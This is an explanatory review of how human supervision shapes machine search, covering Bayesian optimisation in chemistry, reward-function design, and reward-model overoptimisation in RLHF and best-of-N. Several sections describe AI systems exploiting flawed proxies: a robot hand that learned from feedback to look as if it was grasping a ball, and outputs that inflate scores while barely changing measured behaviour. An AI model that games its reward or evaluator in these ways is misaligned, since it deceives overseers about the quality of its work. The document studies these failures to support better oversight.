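# How the quality of human supervision affects decisions made with machine search

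## What does a supervisor contribute when a machine does the searching?

Machine search is the automatic generation and comparison of many candidate solutions to a problem. Chemists use it to tune reactions, and engineers use it to design parts. Training a machine-learning model is also a search through the model's possible settings. A supervisor is the person who sets the goal or the starting beliefs for a search, gives feedback, checks results or makes the final decision. Researchers in computer science, psychology, law and several laboratory sciences study how the quality of the supervisor's work affects the results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) traces some of their questions back through decades of research on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

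Every search needs an objective, which is the score it is designed to raise. The intended task is what the supervisor wants done, whether or not anyone has written it down correctly. Much of the subject concerns the difference between the objective and the intended task.

### One cycle of a reaction search

*Bayesian optimization- and high-throughput-guided synthesis of monofluoroalkenes* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of a search in chemistry. The researchers wanted to join two molecules by a reaction that breaks carbon–fluorine bonds, which are strong and hard to break selectively. They had to find a combination of catalyst, base, solvent and temperature that would do this well.

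The supervisor first sets the goal. The chemists chose yield, the percentage of the possible product that a reaction delivers, measured under a fixed laboratory protocol. Their broader aim was to find a practical route to a family of molecules that interest drug designers.

Next comes the prior, the supervisor's belief about where good solutions lie. It entered twice here. The chemists drew up a table of 376 conditions from published precedent, the reagents they could get and what they could practically handle, and the search could pick only from that table. They then chose five starting experiments by analogy with related reactions instead of drawing them at random. (Other methods write the belief into the calculation itself, with a weight that fades as results come in.)

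The starting experiments showed only sparse reactivity. Gao and colleagues' machine used the yields from these experiments to select 24 more conditions, the best of which gave 39%, and then another 24, the best of which gave 65%. This feedback is the third place where the supervisor contributes. An instrument produced the yields, so the chemists' judgement lay in deciding what to measure and how. In other searches people produce the numbers themselves. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues, 2026) used a trained human panel to assess samples when optimising two plant-based dairy products.

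A check is an inspection of a result before anyone accepts it. Gao and colleagues used a second analytical method to confirm selected readings from their follow-up experiments. *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence* (Sin, Chau and colleagues, 2025) describes how chemists at the drug company Roche repeated promising reactions in larger quantities, because a reaction that works in a tiny well can fail in a flask.

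Finally, a supervisor decides when to take or give up control. Gao and colleagues let the machine choose 48 experiments, then stopped the search and used the best condition it had found for 970 further pairings of starting materials. The Roche chemists stepped in earlier. In one of their searches, the fourth round brought no improvement, and the algorithm proposed a fifth that would try several reactions in a solvent it had barely explored. The chemists steered it towards the conditions with the best predicted results instead. They also ran the algorithm's proposed round for comparison, and their own choice did better. This is only one override in one campaign, but people rarely test the option they rejected. The developers of the visualisation tool *CIME4R* tried a milder intervention. They halted an optimiser after four cycles and asked chemists to pick the next five experiments using its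 predictions and their own knowledge. All the chemists used at least one experiment to test a ligand (a molecule that binds to the catalyst's metal) that the search had not yet tried.

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when the risks call for it. They say intervening requires both the understanding to see a problem and the power to act on it. They describe three ways oversight can work, each more demanding than the last. A person can take over when the machine fails, detect and override its wrong outputs, or achieve synergy with it, where the two together outperform either alone.

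### How the machine picks the next trial

Both laboratories used Bayesian optimisation, a search method for trials too costly to run by the thousand. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a loop.

The loop starts with a list of past trials, each recorded as a pair (x, y), where x is a set of conditions and y is the measured result. The method assumes that y = f(x) + ε, where f is the unknown relation between conditions and results and ε is noise. A surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, uses the list to predict the result for every untried set of conditions. Each prediction has a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is large where nobody has tried similar conditions.

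An acquisition function combines the two into one number and so ranks the untried conditions. Gao and colleagues used expected improvement:

EI(x) = E[max(0, f(x) − y_best)]

This is the average amount by which a condition would beat the best result so far, with any shortfall counted as zero. Suppose the best yield to date is 39%. A condition with a predicted yield of 40%, give or take 2, has an expected improvement of about 1.4 points. One with a predicted yield of 30%, give or take 15, has about 2.5, so it goes first, although its prediction is worse. The laboratory runs the top-ranked trial, adds the result to the list, and the loop begins again. (To fill a plate of 24, Gao and colleagues' software entered its own prediction as a placeholder after each pick and recalculated the ranking.)

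A fair part of the optimiser's success came from the chemists' choice of conditions to search. Gao and colleagues had measured yields for all 376 conditions, so they could replay the search with random picks after the same five starting experiments. Over 50 replays, random search reached an average best yield of 53.7%, against 65% for the optimiser, and seven replays found the same winning condition. Random search was ahead after the first round, 44.6% to 39%. The optimiser had a clearer advantage in the number of good conditions it found, with 12 above 30% yield against an average of four for random search.

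Reinforcement learning is a different kind of search, and it depends even more heavily on the supervisor. An agent, such as a household robot, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action a in each state s. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The reward function is therefore the objective, and somebody has to supply it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. The usual solution is to estimate the reward from human feedback, such as people's choices between two outputs, and train the agent against that estimate. Metz and colleagues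 also concede that a true reward function may not exist where tastes are subjective and inconsistent.

### The parts of good supervision

Metz and colleagues drew seven qualities of good feedback from a survey of 141 papers, including precision, unbiasedness, informativeness and ease. Besides feedback, supervision includes goals, priors, checks and handovers. Most of what can go right or wrong with supervision falls under five headings: accuracy, systematic bias, coverage, timing and effort.

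Accuracy is how close a judgement comes to the truth. Some errors are random, and repetition reveals them, which is why it helps that the Roche chemists ran each reaction on their hand-designed plates twice. Systematic bias is error in one direction, and repeating the judgement doesn't reduce it. Metz and colleagues cite people's tendency to give more positive than negative ratings and to prefer outputs that are longer or sound more expert. Measuring such a bias requires a reference set with known answers, and people often turn to human feedback because they don't have one.

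Coverage is the share of what matters that the supervisor has taken into account. Thomas and colleagues simulated experts who told an optimiser which variables to use in a test problem with six relevant variables and 194 irrelevant ones. The strong expert included each relevant variable with probability 0.9 and each irrelevant one with probability 0.01. The weak expert's probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1, so on average it named about one relevant variable and 19 irrelevant ones. When the optimiser consulted the weak expert only once, at the start, it did worse than random search.

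Timing made some difference to that result. When Thomas and colleagues consulted the weak expert 16 times during the search instead of once, the shortfall from the best possible value fell from 3.20 to 2.68. Each extra consultation is another chance to add missing variables, but it also brings in more irrelevant ones. Effort is the time and concentration that supervision requires, and it limits the other four. A demonstration can give a robot more information than a rating can, but it takes longer and tires the person giving it.

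### Error, divergence and fit

Poor supervision can show up in three outcomes. An error is a particular mistake that somebody accepts, such as a false reading or a bad condition. Divergence is the gap between a result's score on the objective and how well it serves the intended task. Fit is how well the result serves that task, whatever its score.

Roche's chemists already had a high-yield process for one step in making a drug ingredient, but it also produced an impurity that was very hard to remove. Even with accurate yield readings, yield alone was a poor measure of how good the process was. A new search scored selectivity (how cleanly the reaction makes the wanted product) as well as yield. In gram-scale trials, the impurity then fell from 3.8% to under 0.5%.

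In a different reaction, with a nickel catalyst, two plates that a chemist designed by hand gave a best yield of about 5%. This was poor fit with hardly any divergence, because the results scored badly and were also of no use. The chemists working on this reaction also made an error that did little damage. They expected the choice of ligand to matter most, but the nickel compound they started from mattered far more, and the best conditions worked equally well with no added ligand. Because their search space included four such nickel compounds as well as 50 ligands, the machine could still find good conditions, eventually reaching a yield of 76%.

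### Where early mistakes go

That error was discovered because the search could produce results that contradicted it. Luo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making* that many early mistakes stay hidden. They divide a joint decision into four stages: people and machines determine which attributes matter, assign weights to them, aggregate the information into an overall assessment, and decide. For the chemist, the attributes might be yield, purity and cost, and the weights would determine how much yield is worth giving up for a cleaner product. Yu and colleagues warn that such weights are hard to set when goals conflict.

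At the aggregation stage, the machine does most of the work. Luo and colleagues say that earlier mistakes become "progressively harder to detect" here because the mathematics obscures their source. An attribute left out at the start is missing from everything that follows. A bad final decision may reveal that something went wrong, but people then have to work out at which stage. Luo and colleagues say that users who have accepted each earlier output without question may accept the last one too, or may turn against the whole system after a single bad outcome.

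An omission from Gao and colleagues' table could go unnoticed. The table's 376 entries are less than half a percent of the possible combinations of its catalysts, bases and solvents. The winning condition came from a block of 88 entries that all used one catalyst. If a different catalyst would have done better in the same solvent, neither the optimiser nor the random replays could have found it, because both drew on the same table.

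Luo and colleagues wrote a narrative review, choosing studies to represent ideas without trying to be exhaustive. They say that nobody has yet tested their framework in controlled experiments. The review gives a plausible account of how mistakes spread, but does not measure how often they spread or how much harm they do.

### Whose supervision researchers have studied

Evidence on supervision comes from three kinds of supervisor. One kind is simulated supervisors, which are programs that stand in for people, such as Thomas and colleagues' strong and weak experts. They let the researcher set the quality of supervision exactly and change nothing else. But each simulated expert's mistakes are independent of one another, whereas a chemist who overlooks one catalyst for a bad reason may well overlook related catalysts for the same reason.

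*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) recounts a game in which 50 expert chemists looked for the best of 1,728 reaction conditions, with five experiments per "workday" and 20 workdays. Chemists had measured all the yields beforehand. The players' first picks were better on average than the optimiser's, but the optimiser overtook them within three workdays and found the best conditions in all 50 of its games. Many of the chemists stopped too early. A review of the field, *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), reports that the optimiser in this benchmark was more consistent and, on average, more efficient. The game tested only how well players chose the next experiment and when to stop. The researchers had already set the goal and the list of conditions, and a chemist's knowledge might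 matter most in making those choices.

*Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) reports tests with simulated experts of varying ability and then with six chemical engineering postgraduates, who helped an optimiser design a reactor. The collaboration outperformed the optimiser alone throughout, though six students are a small sample.

Practitioners at work, like the chemists at Roche, have real goals and bear the consequences, but their cases usually lack a clean comparison. The search that removed most of the impurity took four weeks, against six months for the original process, but the chemists who set it up already knew which impurity to avoid. Thomas and colleagues compared their system with a professional food scientist in a working laboratory, giving both the same amount of time. The system reached a best score of 0.992 and the scientist 0.850.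 However, the comparison included only one scientist, and a language model had done the expert's job of choosing what the system should vary.

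## Why does stronger search make supervision errors more costly?

An imperfect score does limited harm if its error is small for every option the search can reach. Write V(x) for the true value of an option x, meaning how well it serves the intended task, and S(x) for its score. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the best score and b the option with the best true value. Then

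V(a) ≥ S(a) − ε ≥ S(b) − ε ≥ V(b) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because a has the best score. Choosing by score therefore loses at most 2ε, however many options the search compares.

The guarantee depends on its condition holding for every option. People build and test a score on familiar options, but a search selects options that score unusually well, and many of those are unfamiliar. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models, which estimate the reward from people's choices between outputs, and gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training examples, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. This mistake does no harm until a search produces answers that are far too long. Such a score is a proxy, an objective that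 stands in for the intended task but matches it imperfectly.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) makes the same point with a bound on the reward model's error after optimisation in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The bound combines the reward model's error on its training examples with an amplification factor, which measures how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from those examples.

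### Two worked examples

Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score adds independent normal noise with the same standard deviation. The machine generates N candidates and keeps the one with the best score, a method known as best-of-N. Value and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of any high score is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the general formula, which for a value X and noise Z that both average zero is

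E[X | score = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average score of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. More search helps here, but the gap between score and true value grows from 1.09 to 2.29, so a supervisor who takes the score at face value will be more disappointed. Choosing with a perfect score would have given average true values of 1.54 and 3.24, so the loss from noise also roughly doubles, from 0.45 to 0.95.

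Now suppose that one candidate in 500 has a flaw that gives it a score of 5 and a true value of −1. The others have standard normal values, and the score measures them perfectly. The chance that at least one candidate is flawed is 2% with 10 candidates and about 86% with 1,000. If a flawed candidate is present, it almost always gets the highest score.

| Candidates | Noise everywhere: true value of winner | Rare flaw: chance that one is present | Rare flaw: true value of winner |
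|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 2% | 1.49 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 18% | 1.87 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 86% | −0.43 |

The score with the rare flaw is much more accurate on average, with a mean absolute error of 0.012 against 0.80 for the noisy score. It is also better for choosing among 10 or 100 candidates, but it does very badly among 1,000. The 2ε bound still holds, but ε is now 6, so it limits the loss only to 12.

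The winner's expected value peaks at about 1.94 with around 60 candidates. A supervisor who had tried the score only on small batches would have seen steady improvement and had little reason to stop. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If two scores differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of candidates, the expected values of their winners among N candidates differ by at most Nδ times the range of possible true values. A flaw at the top therefore stays mostly hidden until N approaches 1/δ, which is 500 in this example. The paper also shows that testing a score on a finite set of candidates cannot prove it safe for searches larger than that set.

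### Heavy-tailed error

Whether more search helps depends largely on how quickly large errors become rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition of a heavy-tailed distribution: e^(tx) · P(error > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. In words, the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.)

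A candidate can get an extremely high score because its true value is high or because the error in its score is large. If errors are standard normal, an error of 11 is about 36,000 times less likely than an error of 10, so one extra unit of true value makes an extreme score far more likely, and the highest scores tend to belong to the best candidates. If errors follow a standard Laplace distribution, whose tails fall exponentially, the ratio between the likelihoods of two errors one unit apart is about 2.7, however large the errors are. For a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the ratio between errors of 10 and 11 is only 1.4, and it approaches 1 as the errors grow. With such heavy-tailed errors, an extreme score carries almost no information about true value.

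Gui and colleagues prove a theorem based on this reasoning, assuming that true values lie within fixed limits and errors are independent of them. With normal errors, the winner's expected true value rises towards the maximum as the number of candidates grows. With Laplace errors, it levels off somewhere between the average and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, so a huge search does no better than picking at random. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a rise and then a fall. With 30 degrees of freedom, the theorem still predicts a fall, but it comes too late to appear within 512 candidates.

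True values can have heavy tails too. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that optimisation stays useful when the true goal has a heavier tail than the error. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

Errors with light tails can still cause harm if they depend on the option's value. Kwa and colleagues construct a simple case in which true values are standard normal. The score is exact for options with true values outside the range −1 to 1. For options within that range, the score adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every value, and its tails are light. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to options within that range that received large positive noise, and the expected true value of an option with an extreme score falls back to zero.

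Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply the idea to questions with right and wrong answers. Selection succeeds when the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. When N, the number of sampled answers, is small, this depends mostly on which group usually scores higher. When N is large, it depends mostly on which group has the longer upper tail of scores. As N grows, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall.

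The last pattern occurs with normal scores when correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger spread (σ_w > σ_c). Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at around

N* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²]

Suppose the means differ by 1 and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, N* is about 3,000, and if their standard deviation is 1.5, N* is about 7. N* is a rough scale for the crossover, and accuracy may peak somewhere else, but a modest increase in the spread of wrong answers can reduce N* sharply.

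### Low average error and high regret

People usually judge a reward model by its average error on typical outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a low average error does not guarantee low regret, where regret is the shortfall in true value compared with a better way of choosing.

The setup has a fixed prompt, a true reward between zero and some maximum, and a language model that supplies candidate answers. The search can use the language model's probabilities and the proxy's scores, but not the true reward. The proxy's error, ε_RM, is the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true reward over the language model's ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the language model gives the answers that the better method would choose. If the better method always gives one particular answer, and the language model gives that answer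 once in 400 attempts, C is 400.

For any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the language model's probabilities allow, there is some combination of true reward and proxy for which

regret ≥ ¼ · √C · ε_RM

With C = 400 and an average error of 0.05, the regret can be at least 0.25. A better selection rule or more computing power cannot remove this regret, because an error on one answer in 400 barely affects the average. This worst-case result shows that a low average error is not enough evidence of safety, but it doesn't show how often real reward models go wrong in this way.

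### Experiments on overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when further search raises the proxy's score but lowers the true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true values. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy.

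The true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score went on rising. To measure the amount of search, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance, which tells how far the probabilities of a system's outputs have moved from where they started. For best-of-N it equals log N − (N − 1)/N. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

which peaks at d = α/2β. They chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it went on to predict results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training labels gave better results and less overoptimisation. Independent normal noise alone cannot produce a fall, as the first worked example shows, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed most of it to proxies failing on unfamiliar answers.

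*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 study's curve for reinforcement learning, which replaces βd with β log d, also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and the people choosing which answers to compare know nothing about those rewards. The gain in true reward can then be no more than

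σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, further search cannot raise this ceiling, and only more feedback can. The feedback also buys less and less. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the second limit by about 37% if p = 1 and by about 84% if p = 0.01.

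Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over exactly that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For their smallest proxy, the best gain achieved followed √(log M) closely, with an R² of 0.992, against 0.571 for a straight line in M. (A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so this proxy's results hardly distinguish the two.)

Tests on existing reward models suggest that overoptimisation is less common than the 2022 curves might imply. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per question. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. In one of the six, correctness clearly rose, peaked at two candidates, and then fell. In three others, adding even a second candidate reduced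 correctness, and in one of these the loss reached 17 percentage points with all 32 candidates.

A separate test used mathematics problems, with 256 answers to each. There was no statistically clear fall when the reward models were given both the question and the answer.

These results are consistent with the earlier curves, which came from smaller proxies and much larger searches. A search over 32 answers will probably miss a flaw that occurs in one answer in 500. Kwa and colleagues looked further into the tail of one reward model's scores by searching for strings of text that scored unusually high. They found no strong evidence of heavy tails in that model or in a second, smaller one, and suspect that the 2022 decline came from errors that depended on true value.

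### Limiting the search

The simplest remedy is to stop the search earlier, but this requires knowing where to stop. Gui and colleagues used half of each task's data to check for problems among the top-scoring candidates and, where they found them, to choose a cap on the number of candidates. They then tested the cap on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, capping raised correctness by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 combinations and 9.2 points in the six problem cases. An ordinary measure of how well the reward model ranked answers predicted where a cap would help about as accurately as this check did. Both methods need questions with known answers.

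Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no known answers. It fits two normal distributions to the scores, treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and uses the formula for N* to decide when to stop. If a flaw gives a group of wrong answers the highest scores, the rule will treat them as correct and give a misleading result.

*Best-of-Tails* (2026) also works without labels, using the shape of the scores' upper tail to adjust how aggressively it selects. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but they found that a simple measure of the spread of top scores did worse than chance at predicting where their cap would help. The shape of the scores alone does not show whether the top-scoring answers are good.

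A cap on the number of candidates can also be too low. In the first worked example, a supervisor who stopped at 10 candidates out of caution would give up more than half the value available from 1,000. Huang and colleagues offer an alternative that discounts high scores on answers the language model would rarely give. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as the number of candidates increased, while their method kept its gains. The method matches the best guarantee possible in their framework, but someone still has to choose the strength of the discount.

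*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines an extreme case, in which a highly capable agent pursues a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes. The paper assumes that optimising an unrelated objective would leave the world far worse off than random behaviour would. For example, an untrained robot acting randomly falls over, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an unrelated objective rearranges everything around it. Under the paper's conditions, without limits on the agent's capabilities, the designer would have to convey an impractically large amount of information about what people want in order to avoid catastrophe. Limiting those capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The result is purely theoretical and depends on someone finding the right amount.

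### Staying near known behaviour

A second remedy lets the search continue but penalises it for moving away from familiar behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, training usually maximises the expected score minus β times the KL distance from the starting model, where β sets the penalty's strength. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty worked like stopping early, because the true score at any given KL distance was the same with or without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

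Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed. For example, a system could behave normally almost all the time but, with probability c/t, produce an output that scores above a very high threshold t. These outputs raise the average score by about c. As t increases, they become so rare that the KL distance shrinks to zero. The system can therefore reach any average score while appearing almost unchanged, even though its true value may be no higher than before.

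When scoring errors are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, a model can't raise its average score much by occasionally producing high-scoring text while staying close to its original behavior. In one test, the highest-scoring text found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, while creating a very large KL distance of 13.35. If light-tailed errors are also independent of true value, the KL penalty works, and relaxing it allows true value to rise without limit.

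Best-of-N is less prone to the heavy-tailed failure because it can choose only among outputs the starting model has produced. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones, the reward best-of-N can reach grows only as a power of log N. This rules out enormous scores at almost no KL distance. A flawed candidate can still win, and one usually does in the second worked example with 1,000 candidates.

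### Updating the objective

A third remedy is to collect new judgements on the outputs that the search has found, retrain the reward model on them and search again. Answers that were unfamiliar in one round become training examples in the next. Gao, Schulman and Hilton predicted from their curve for reinforcement learning that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds would add β · d · log k to the final true score. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round. Repeated rounds would not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

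*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. For most methods the gains faded after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four with every method. Training each new reward model on all the preferences collected so far worked much better than the alternatives.

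Starting each round from the original language model was reliable but limited how far training could go. Continuing from an already optimised model often failed because the model did not recover from overoptimisation in the early rounds. Improving the objective later may therefore not correct a system that has already learned to exploit the old one.

New judgements can correct a proxy only where it differs from the judge's opinion. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiments leave out any gap between the judge's labels and what people want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from the same viewpoint would have kept rewarding this behaviour.

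## How well do people specify the goal they intend?

Suppose an engineer writes a reward function that gives a self-driving car 10 points for completing a trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this example to show how a reasonable-looking objective can miss the intended task. The three outcomes are in the right order. But training maximises the average score, and for a car that crashes on a fraction p of its trips, the average is

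10(1 − p) − 50p = 10 − 60p

The average score is positive as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points, so training would favour it over a parked car, which few designers would intend. For parking to score higher at any crash rate above one in a million, they would have to score a crash at about −10 million.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found the same fault in published research. They calculated scores for nine reward functions, and seven of them gave more points to a drive that ends in a crash halfway than to a car that stays parked. None of the nine required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old manages, by the paper's rough estimate. The strictest would accept about 2,000 times as many crashes as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where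 real-world safety standards don't apply.)

One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained agent crashes constantly, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a competent driver, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Their reply distinguishes between defining the goal and helping the agent learn, two purposes that a reward function often serves at once. Adding rewards or penalties to help the agent learn is called reward shaping. At least 13 of the 19 driving publications they surveyed used it, for example by penalising lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

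A known method adds such hints without changing the goal. The designer chooses a function Φ that scores how promising each state looks. For a step from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a long run, each state's Φ enters the discounted total once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting state's −Φ is left over, and it is the same for every behaviour that starts there, so the ranking of behaviours stays as it was. Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the publications that used shaping, and none of them discussed a guarantee of this kind.

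### Thirty experts on a small grid

Most people who design reward functions work by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the reward function and train again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function this way.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences using a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. Its performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

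A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The simplest correct version gives 1 point whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Designers may be tempted to add points for not being thirsty, since the agent has to drink before it can eat.

The first experiments had no human participants. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 reward functions, leaving out some obviously wrong ones, and trained ten agents with each. They repeated the training with different settings of the learning algorithm and compared the resulting rankings of the reward functions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.04 and 0.12 across different discount factors, and 0.11 across two learning rates, which control how quickly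 an agent updates its estimates. A reward function's rank under one setting therefore barely predicted its rank under another.

Some of those 5,196 reward functions probably described the task wrongly, which makes the low correlations harder to interpret. A smaller comparison largely avoids this problem by using 107 reward functions written by experts, all correct for at least the easier layouts of the grid. It used four algorithms to train agents, and the correlations still ranged only from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward function, agents trained with one algorithm were not hungry for an average of 232,055 steps over the whole of training, compared with 107 steps for agents trained with another. Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfitted when it works well with the algorithm or settings its designer used but does worse than an alternative across a wider range of algorithms or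 settings.

The researchers recruited 30 people from four US research universities for the human study. More than half were doctoral students, and all had researched, used or studied reinforcement learning in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and to train the best agent they could while thinking aloud. The ten best performers would earn a bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 × 6 grid, so the researchers gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

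Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted an invalid reward function, meaning that in at least one layout, an agent that maximised it would have performed differently from one that maximised the simple correct version. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the reward functions were valid, but only 14 were valid with them in opposite corners. A participant whose test runs all happened to use easy layouts might have seen nothing wrong.

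Overfitting was also common. Booth and colleagues retrained agents with every reward function a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms instead of the participant's own choice. They counted a final reward function as overfitted if an earlier attempt clearly beat it with at least one of the three. This was true of 15 of the 22 participants (68%) who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Under one standard algorithm, a participant's final reward function averaged 1,031 steps without hunger, while one they had abandoned averaged 138,092. This test is fairly easy to fail because it compares the final choice with several earlier attempts under three algorithms, and a participant who cared only about their own algorithm may have chosen well.

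Much of this tinkering was unnecessary. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the simple correct reward, yet 97% of participants added shaping.

### Why good and bad states are not enough

Most of the invalid reward functions came from participants mistakenly giving each state points according to how good it was to be in. Booth and colleagues heard this reasoning from 83% of participants. But the algorithm maximises the sum of points over time, so a mediocre state where the agent can stay may be worth more than an excellent one that is hard to reach.

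One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and gave it 1 point, and that being hungry and thirsty was worst and gave it −1. They gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. These scores are easy to defend as judgements of single moments, but the best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation suggests that an agent earns more by staying at the water than by making trips to the food. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks to the food, hungry but not thirsty, and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points. It eats for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, earning 10 more. Then it walks back hungry and thirsty and loses about 9 points. The trip earns 3.7 points over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and about 60% of trips earn less because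 the agent becomes thirsty on the way to the food. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 on most steps. Even if it is thirsty one step in ten, it averages 0.17 per step.

Only 30% of participants mentioned that points accumulate, and recognizing the problem this can cause did not always prevent it. One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for that state. With that function, the agent's best policy in the hardest layouts was to stay hungry.

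The study covers one artificial task, done under time pressure. Professional designers have more time, but they also face tasks with far more than four numbers to set. The researchers could tell when a reward function was wrong because Hungry Thirsty has an exact measure of success, which many real tasks lack.

### People without AI training

Most people describe what they want by naming a result, such as a suitcase in the right room, rather than by assigning points. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*) compared the two approaches. Of the 30 online participants in its main study, 21 had never taken an AI course. Half wrote instructions for a machine, and half predicted what a machine would do with given instructions.

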